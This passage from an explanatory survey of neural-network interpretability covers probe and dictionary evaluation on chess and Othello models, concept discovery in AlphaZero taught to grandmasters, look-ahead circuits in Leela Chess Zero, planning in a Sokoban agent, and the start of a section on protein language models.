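$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Coverage takes the dictionary entry that best matches each property and averages those entries' F1 scores. Board reconstruction can use several entries for each property. It uses one set of 1,000 games to select every entry that is at least 95% precise for some property. On another 1,000 games, it counts a property as present whenever any of the entries selected for it is active, then scores the resulting board.

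Suppose a dictionary has three entries for a knight on f3, one active in openings, one after castling and one in endgames. Each is always right when active but detects only a third of the cases, so its F1 score is $2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \div \tfrac{4}{3} = 0.5$. Coverage for this property is 0.5, but the three entries together find every knight on f3, so reconstruction is perfect. The best results were as follows.

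| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders had clearly found something that the networks learned in training, but they missed some of the board information. Labelled probes could decode nearly the whole board. In Othello, little was lost when several dictionary entries could be combined, so the low coverage probably comes mostly from entries that don't match single squares. Inspecting the entries one at a time would be much harder than the reconstruction score suggests. In chess, more of the information was missing even when entries were combined.

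The properties may also be the wrong ones, since Karvonen and colleagues chose them from their own knowledge of the games. A network may well divide up the position differently from a list of pieces and squares, as the mistake over black and white had already shown, so a low score against their list doesn't prove the dictionary is bad.

### Catching wrong interpretations

When the true board is known, researchers can measure how good an explanation is instead of judging whether it looks plausible. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 entries. The two sizes did equally well on the usual measures, which are the number of active entries and the network's performance with the reconstructed activations. Only the measures based on the true board showed that the larger dictionaries were better.

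High scores can mislead too, as Shi and colleagues point out about the chess results. Board reconstruction already scored 0.52 in an early layer where probes find little information about the board. Many chess pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, so entries that don't really represent the position can still be right about those pieces. The best score of 0.85 is less impressive when compared with that 0.52.

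Garg made a similar comparison for Othello-GPT's probes by asking how much of the board one could predict without working out which discs had changed colour. A simple model that used who had played on each square, and when, but ignored colour changes got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74%, so its score was no evidence that the network had computed the changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99%, compared with 81% for the simple model, which closed 92% of the gap between the simple model and a perfect score. Garg could treat 100% as the true maximum because the moves determine the board. For probes of language models, Garg had to assume a maximum, since nobody knows how much the text reveals about, say, where a city is.

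The rules of the game also make it possible to test methods that detect a network's errors from its activations. Cao and colleagues built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and scores how unusual that shift is compared with legal games. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 75% when the activations were rewritten by the best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder. A detector this weak would be of little use to an auditor, but its weakness would be hard to measure in a domain without explicit rules.

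Researchers can know the true board without knowing which questions to ask about the network. Li and colleagues had the correct colour of every disc but misjudged how the network stored it until someone thought of different labels. A readable board also doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour. Cao and colleagues describe how Vafa and colleagues tested the Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two different sequences of moves led to the same board, the network could accept a next move after one sequence and reject it after the other. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid.

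## Do game engines hold concepts that people lack?

Researchers could decode Othello-GPT's board because they already had words for everything on it. A network that plays better than any person might also use ideas that nobody has named, and no one can train a probe for those. The usual example is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suspect that it reflected a general concept that people don't yet understand.

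Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025, first circulated in 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and teach them to people. They picture human knowledge, $H$, and the machine's knowledge, $M$, as overlapping circles. McGrath and colleagues had shown that the overlap contains many textbook chess concepts. Schut and colleagues wanted the part of $M$ outside $H$, where they place AlphaGo's 37th move. Hewitt and colleagues expect even apparently shared concepts to differ on close inspection, as king safety did in Stockfish, so the boundary may be less sharp than the circles suggest.

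### Searching for an idea without a name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction $v$ in one layer's activations. They were looking for ideas that motivate a plan, so they worked with sequences of moves instead of single positions. The researchers took the line that AlphaZero's search chose and an inferior line that it had also explored, and recorded the activations after each move $t$, written $z_t^+$ for the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for the inferior one. They then solved

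$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

Under this condition, the concept must be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the inferior one. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries, leaves most entries at zero. The problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. (As written, a vector of zeros would qualify, so a usable version needs the chosen line to score higher by some margin.)

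Suppose a layer has only three activations and the required margin is 1. In one comparison, the chosen line's activations exceed the inferior line's by 0, 2 and −3. The smallest vector that meets the margin is (0, 0, −⅓), which uses only the third activation. A second inferior line gives differences of 1, 2 and 1. The first vector scores −⅓ on this comparison, which is below the margin, and the smallest vector that satisfies both conditions is (0, ½, 0). Extra comparisons rule out directions that fit the earlier ones by chance, which is why Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several inferior ones that branched off at different moves.

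The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. To favour advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, disagreed about the best move.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that feeds the choice of move, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. The difference could also arise if the positions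 in AlphaZero's games were more varied, but the researchers point out that the raw boards from those games spanned slightly fewer directions than the human ones, 728 against 730. This only partly addresses the concern, because unusual arrangements of familiar pieces hardly affect the count for raw boards.

### Which concepts survived

Many of the resulting vectors could represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To remove such vectors, Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could help another network. They collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the concept's inequalities. They then trained a student network to imitate the move probabilities of AlphaZero's final network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero's network, the latest one whose top move matched the final network's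 in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

Students learned a concept's positions faster from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of what they learned was general chess skill. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

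The other filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted a set of perpendicular directions from the activations on human games, $u_i^h$, and another from those on AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$. They then measured how much worse the human directions were at reconstructing the concept:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2$$

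They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both filters.

A concept can pass the novelty filter without being wholly new. If the human directions reconstruct 60% of a vector's squared length and AlphaZero's reconstruct 70%, the difference is positive. But the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so its directions should have some advantage even for an idea that people know. The filter also compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea without ever playing it. Still, chess has a long written record to compare with, which researchers lack when they find unlabelled features in models of cells.

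In one prototype of a concept the method found, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Schut and colleagues expect most players to continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead played 37.Qc1, moving the queen to White's back rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but in AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

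### Teaching four grandmasters

The study's four participants were all current or former world champions in some form of chess. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts that the others didn't see. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

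| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and some of the moves "something new" or "not natural". One wrote that the positions were "very complicated", and in another comment a player described an idea as hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

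Nobody told the four grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept or what the concept was, yet they seem to have learned something from AlphaZero that neither the program nor the researchers had put into words. This doesn't fit neatly into a classification that the AI researcher Donald Michie made in 1988. As *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, Michie called machine learning "strong" if it could state its hypotheses, and "ultrastrong" if it could also teach them to a person.

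### Did they learn concepts?

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three zeros and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles can't give a standard error below about 0.32. The average could still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, but this treats the 13 results as independent when they came from only four people. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

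A bigger problem is that the experiment with grandmasters had no control group. Schut and colleagues had compared prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games when teaching student networks, but not when teaching people. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved just as much, through practice or because they had learned to look for strange, quiet moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. Kramnik had also already studied AlphaZero's games for the work with McGrath and colleagues. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two tests prevents anyone from deliberately making one test harder, but with four puzzles per concept, the difficulty could easily differ a lot by chance.

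The Lichess post also questions whether one of the study's puzzles shows a concept that people lack. A grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5, to provoke the pawn move h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. At move 13, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it is still on h7. Strong players know the idea of provoking a weakness, and the post suggests that they miss moves like 9.Bg5 because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, rather than because they lack a concept.

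In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the two positions have in common. They built a graph of how the concept relates to labelled ones and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. These links narrow the search for a description of the concept but don't provide one. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

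*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test, which the grandmasters did not take, to distinguish understanding a concept from calculating moves. After the teaching, people would look at new positions and predict whether the concept is present, or how strongly. Researchers would compare these predictions with the network's value for the concept, rather than score whether people found the best move.

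### What Go players took from engines

Professional Go offers a larger but less controlled test of whether people can learn from engines. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Shin and colleagues (2023) found that human play improved after AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines one way the style of play changed, using professional games from 1980 to 2026.

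The researchers measured tension, meaning how much unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. KataGo estimates which player will own each point at the end of the game. The researchers placed a stone on a random empty point, recorded how these estimates changed for each group of stones and each contested area, and repeated this many times. Parts whose estimates changed together got a strong link, adjusted for distance and other features of the position. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, and it is high when a single move can affect many groups at once.

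Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2008, when it began to rise. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed above its old level. Since 2016, professionals' middlegame tension has been close to that of the open-source engine Leela Zero. AlphaGo can't account for the whole change, because the rise began eight years before its match with Lee, around the time of earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone. If engines caused much of the change, players learned from their moves and evaluations without anyone having to interpret a network. But human error rates still climb through the late middlegame, while those of the engines Cerioli and colleagues tested seem to stay low. Players may have adopted the kind of position engines play without gaining the engines' ability to calculate in it, much as the Lichess post argues about chess.

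### New combinations, unnamed concepts and concepts beyond human grasp

The chess study best supports the claim that game engines combine familiar concepts in new ways. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts they found often combine known ideas in ways that break with human principles, and that AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board than people do. An auditor who could read king safety, space and material from AlphaZero's activations would have most of what they needed to describe 37.Qc1 afterwards, but might still have predicted the rook capture. To predict such moves better, they would also need to know how the network weighs these concepts against each other in that kind of position.

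People might instead be able to learn a concept they have no word for, recognising new examples without being able to define it in existing terms. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AlphaZero study, read its results this way and call the concepts "alien, but learnable". The results fit that reading but don't establish it, since better calculation or practice could also have raised the scores. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might work, but compare this to describing a house every time because the word "house" doesn't exist.

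An auditor could work with an unnamed concept. People who had learned it from examples could label new positions, and researchers could use those labels to train a probe. Giving the concept a familiar name would be riskier. If the auditor called the concept behind 37.Qc1 "piece activity", they might expect the network to treat piece activity as a human player does, and overlook the positions where it doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words partly to guard against this mistake.

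The study provides no evidence of concepts beyond human grasp. Scores didn't improve on three concepts and fell on two, but with four puzzles per concept, that could be chance. The 97.6% of concepts that failed the teachability filter aren't evidence either, because the filter tested whether networks could learn them, not people. Lomasov and colleagues call the later layers of their chess transformer "alien", but failing to find known concepts there doesn't show what those layers contain instead.

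Game engines may hold concepts that people lack. The philosophical essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that there are many ways to divide up the world, that a system's needs and design influence which way it uses, and that more useful concepts than ours may exist. Chris Olah has similarly predicted that networks will become harder to interpret once they exceed human ability. The opposing natural abstractions hypothesis is that basic features of the world lead almost any learner to the same concepts. The essay concludes that AI will probably share our concepts of everyday objects such as dogs but form alien ones in physics and mathematics. It treats chess concepts as a separate case because people invented them for a game. An engine plays by the same rules as a person and also aims to win, which should favour shared concepts, but it doesn't have a person's limits of memory and time.

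If a network relied on concepts that no person could learn, an auditor could not vouch for it by understanding its reasons. They could still test its behaviour from outside, or ask the system for an explanation if it could give one, though the essay points out that the system might mislead them. Another network might also help by flagging the positions where such a concept applies, since the student networks learned concepts from examples without any description. But the auditor would then have to trust that network as well.

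## If the algorithm inside an engine is known, does it predict the engine's moves?

Someone could know every concept in a network and still not know the procedure that turns those concepts into a move. Researchers have looked for such a procedure in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design and is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. They have mainly studied its policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, running without the engine's search. In recent versions, this network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes tokens. This helps researchers because information about a move tends to be stored in the activations of the squares involved.

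### Future moves in the activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network works out later moves before it chooses the first one. They studied a version called T82-768x15x24h, which has 768 activations per square, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. They first retrained it slightly to ignore earlier positions in the game.

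The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a far smaller Leela network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third half-move, counting each player's turn as one.

Their main method was activation patching. For each puzzle, they changed one piece on the board in a way that made the solution fail but barely affected the small network. They then ran the large network on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the solution less likely, the original activations had held information the network needed. They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move.

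In layer 10, replacing the square where the third half-move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the target of the first half-move, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

The information on h4 has to reach g6, because the network calculates the probability of a move only from the squares where it starts and ends. An attention head has 64 × 64 weights, one for each pair of squares, that control how much information flows from one square to another. In head 12 of layer 12, the weight from the target square of the third half-move to the target square of the first was often large. When Jenner and colleagues set this one weight to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights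 in that head to zero had much less effect.

They also trained a probe with the same form as an attention weight. Given the first half-move's target square $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ as a possible target for the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{T}U^{T}V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation vector of square $y$, the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe found the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

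This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles were specially selected. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects were weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they didn't work out the exact algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines of play.

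### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of look-ahead in the same retrained network as far as the seventh half-move, the player's own fourth move. Probes predicted that move's target square far less accurately than the targets of nearer moves, but still better than probes on an untrained network did.

How much a future move mattered depended on the type of puzzle. The future move's square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved somewhere else, but very little when the player captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Head 12 of layer 12 carried information back from future moves mainly in puzzles that end in checkmate, while head 17 of the same layer was more active in other puzzles. A researcher who had studied only checkmates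 would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good lines. Disrupting the third half-move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines. Cruz doesn't rule out that these results come from sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning.

### Solved midway, then lost

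Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved, so their results couldn't show what happens when the look-ahead and the output disagree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines such cases in the original T82 network, which receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one.

The researchers read out the move each layer would choose. To do this, they switched off everything later layers add, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the network's own output stage. These read-outs played recognisable chess and got stronger in later layers. The table gives their playing strength and the probability they gave to the correct move in one puzzle, where Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the last.

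| Read-out after | Playing strength (Elo) | Probability of Qxf1+ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 59.3% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2268 | 5.8% |

The network instead chose a quiet queen move to c8, to which it assigned a probability of 37%. Yet when given the resulting positions, it estimated Black's winning chances at 99.8% after the capture and less than 1% after the queen move.

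They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct first move was the network's top choice at some layer but not in the output. For a puzzle to count, the network had to find the rest of the solution after being given the first move. They used the same difficulty tests as Jenner and colleagues, under which the network solved 23,601 puzzles. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution.

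The look-ahead was still working in most of the forgotten puzzles. Probes read the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers could use 5,597 of the forgotten puzzles for their patching test, which found look-ahead in 86% of them. In the f1 puzzle, setting the single attention weight to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of the small probability that remained in the output depended on that weight.

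It is harder to establish that look-ahead produced the midway solutions. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led at layer 13, and removed the attention weight. The correct move lost its lead in 30% of them, compared with 10% when they removed the head's other weights. Removing the matching weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. But some midway solutions probably come from cruder heuristics. The early layers favour captures, and the capture on f1 was already the top choice at layer 0, before the network could have calculated much.

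### What overrode the solution

In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each square separately) was what displaced it. To find out what the late layers preferred, the researchers used terms from Stockfish 8's handwritten formula, such as king safety and threats. For a concept $c$, a layer's preference is the average change in $c$ that its moves would bring about:

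$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80% and the quiet move 20% has a preference of −30. If a later layer gives them 10% and 90%, its preference is +5.

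Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the engine's own king and limited the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift caused the failures, the researchers used ordinary positions to find the direction in activation space that changes each preference fastest, then pushed the activations along it. Giving less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, recovering 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

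On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had originally solved, so the change did more than restore solutions that earlier layers had found. It made the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because many solutions are checks and sacrifices. The experiment supports the explanation that a preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead, but it can't show that this was the cause in each recovered puzzle. The researchers also don't know how the final layer implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but tested the cause in only one.

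### Would the mechanism have predicted the move?

An auditor in 2024 who knew how the look-ahead works and had checked that it was active in the f1 puzzle would naturally, but wrongly, have predicted that the network captures on f1. Across the two sets of hard puzzles, the rule "the network plays the solution that its look-ahead represents" would hold for the 23,601 solved puzzles and fail for the 8,648 forgotten ones, an error rate of about 27%. The look-ahead did affect the output, but the auditor would not have known about a stronger influence on the move.

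The rule does better on less selective puzzles. The figures for the general set imply that the network forgot about 450 of the 10,000. Sacrifices appear in 57% of those and in 26% of the solved puzzles. Among puzzles that the network either solved or forgot, it forgot about 10% of those with a sacrifice and about 3% of the others. An auditor who knows about the preference for safety knows where to look for failures, but the network still gets most sacrifices right, and the explanation doesn't identify in advance the ones it will get wrong.

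The final output alone would have revealed the failures but not their cause. The network might never have found the solution, or its training might have rewarded the quiet move. The layer-by-layer read-out was evidence against the first explanation. To test the second, the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets. The search gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits, so the training would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up. An auditor couldn't fix the problem by removing the last layer, because that layer adds about 600 Elo points to the network's playing strength.

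Predicting the network's output is also not enough to predict the engine's move, because search can change the choice. With enough search, the complete engine finds the forgotten solutions because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice as winning. The policy network's low probability for the move only delays this, but on a short time limit the engine may still miss the solution.

### Tracing a missed mate

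Jenner and colleagues started from a guess about what the network computes. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break down the whole computation without such a guess. They studied BT4-1024x15x32h, a larger and stronger Leela network. Since superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, they trained transcoders to imitate the feed-forward layers and similar sparse modules to imitate attention. Each module has 16,384 features, with 30 active on any square.

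Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for the consistency of the positions that activated them. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. The players scored the attention features without seeing which squares the information came from, which probably made these features harder to interpret.

To explain a move, Lin and colleagues deleted active features one at a time and recorded how much the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features and measured how deleting each one affected the later ones. The result is a graph that runs from the board to the move.

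In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). A bishop on d3 supports the queen, and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. The network gave the mate a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to capturing the knight with a pawn. Such failures are rare, since the same network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

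The graph contained the right features. Three attention features carried information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and blocking that flow lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it was correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%.

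The network gave Qxh7 a probability of only 28.8% because of one of the player's own pawns, on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate. A feature in the first layer detects the player's own pawns, and deleting that feature on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%.

Lin and colleagues explain this through the queen on h3, which the g2 pawn protects. Deleting the pawn feature made a later feature for queen exchanges 37% weaker. They take this to mean that the network now treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. With the pawn in place, they argue, the network overrates its defensive position and becomes less sensitive to an immediate win. On this account, deleting the feature produces the right move for a poor reason, because the network moves the queen when it seems to be in danger and may be no better at recognising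 the mate.

Their tests of the individual steps support only part of their explanation. Directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the mate's probability by 3.6 percentage points, whereas deleting the pawn feature had raised it by 62. Deleting the pawn feature also moved a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7, but adding that threat on g7 by hand lowered the probability of the pawn capture by only about three points. Most of the pawn feature's effect must come through other routes or from several changes acting together. The g2 pawn clearly matters to the network's choice here, but why it matters is still partly a guess.

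Lin and colleagues also checked 21 of the roughly 490,000 features in all the modules against handwritten rules. The table gives the precision and recall of four of those 21.

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Squares an enemy rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Target of the player's own queen or rook checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

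The simple features fit their rules perfectly, but the tactical ones don't. The researchers suspect that low recall often means the rule is too coarse, because the network may divide a concept such as a mate threat among several narrower features. That is plausible, but an auditor who monitored only the last feature in the table would miss nine in ten of the threats it is named for.

Some features remained uninterpretable. Lin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including errors in the modules' imitation of the network and people's limited ability to recognise patterns that involve the whole board. Language models couldn't reliably label the features. The researchers studied one network and explained only selected positions in detail. They didn't test whether someone could use the features to predict moves in new positions.

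### A plan that predicts what an agent will do

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make a level unsolvable, for instance by pushing a box into a corner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Nobody had given the network a model of the game or a search procedure. It has three layers that keep a memory from step to step, and it updates them three times before each move.

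For every square, the researchers trained probes to predict from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if at all. They could fill in the correct answers only after watching the whole level, so a good score, unlike one on a probe for king safety, means that the activations predict the agent's behaviour. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its square in one layer and did far better than a probe trained on the visible board.

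Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate.

They then tried to change the plan, much as Nanda and colleagues had changed Othello-GPT's board. They took the direction that a probe associates with a prediction, such as "the player will never step here", and added it to the activations of a chosen square.

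The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They marked the short route as unused, pointed the first step towards the long one, and counted a success only if the agent completed the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random directions of similar size.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
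| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Decoding the Sokoban agent's plan came closer to predicting behaviour than finding look-ahead in Leela did. One reason is that Bush and colleagues defined the plan by everything the agent went on to do, whereas Jenner and colleagues looked for the correct continuation of a puzzle, which Leela may represent without playing. But the Sokoban agent can revise its plan after someone has read it, and some decoded plans lacked a necessary step. Even in the best layer, about one in five attempts to change a box's route failed, on levels the researchers had designed for the test.

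## What has been found inside protein models?

In chess, Othello and Sokoban, researchers can use the rules to label any position correctly. Proteins have no such rules, but biologists have spent decades describing them. A protein is a chain of twenty common kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does.

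A protein language model learns from these strings alone. In the ESM family, which Meta developed, the training program hides a random set of positions $M$ in each protein, and the model has to predict the missing amino acids from the visible ones. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* gives the loss as

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

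Protein kinases, for example, are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and most of them have the letters HRD at the site of the reaction. If the program hides the D, a model that gives D a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, while one that guesses evenly among the twenty amino acids has a loss of 3.0. Recognising a kinase therefore helps the model lower its loss, even though nobody tells it what a kinase is.

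Early studies of these models looked at attention. In *From conservation scores to language models*, Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) review results in which up to 63% of the strongest attention weights linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. They caution that this correlation doesn't prove that the model relies on structure for its predictions.

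### Matching features to a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer produces 320 numbers for every amino acid, and each autoencoder represented them as a combination of features from a dictionary of 10,240. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed protein descriptions. The concepts include binding sites, disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines) and domains (sections that recur in many proteins).

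Like Karvonen and colleagues in chess, Simon and Zou used the F1 score, but they had to change how they calculated recall. One feature activates on just two amino acids in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test data contained 45 tyrosine recombinase domains, and the feature's precision on them was perfect. But the domains are long, so its recall per amino acid was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the feature activates anywhere inside it. The feature activates in all 45 domains, so its recall per domain is 1.0, and its F1 score rises from 0.02 to 1.

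The change avoids penalizing very specific features, but makes a match easier to achieve. Simon and Zou counted a match when the F1 score was above 0.5 in both halves of their data. With a recall of 1, a precision of just over a third is enough, so almost two thirds of a matching feature's activations can lie outside the concept. A matching feature also doesn't necessarily mark where a domain begins and ends.

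The table shows the highest counts for any layer.

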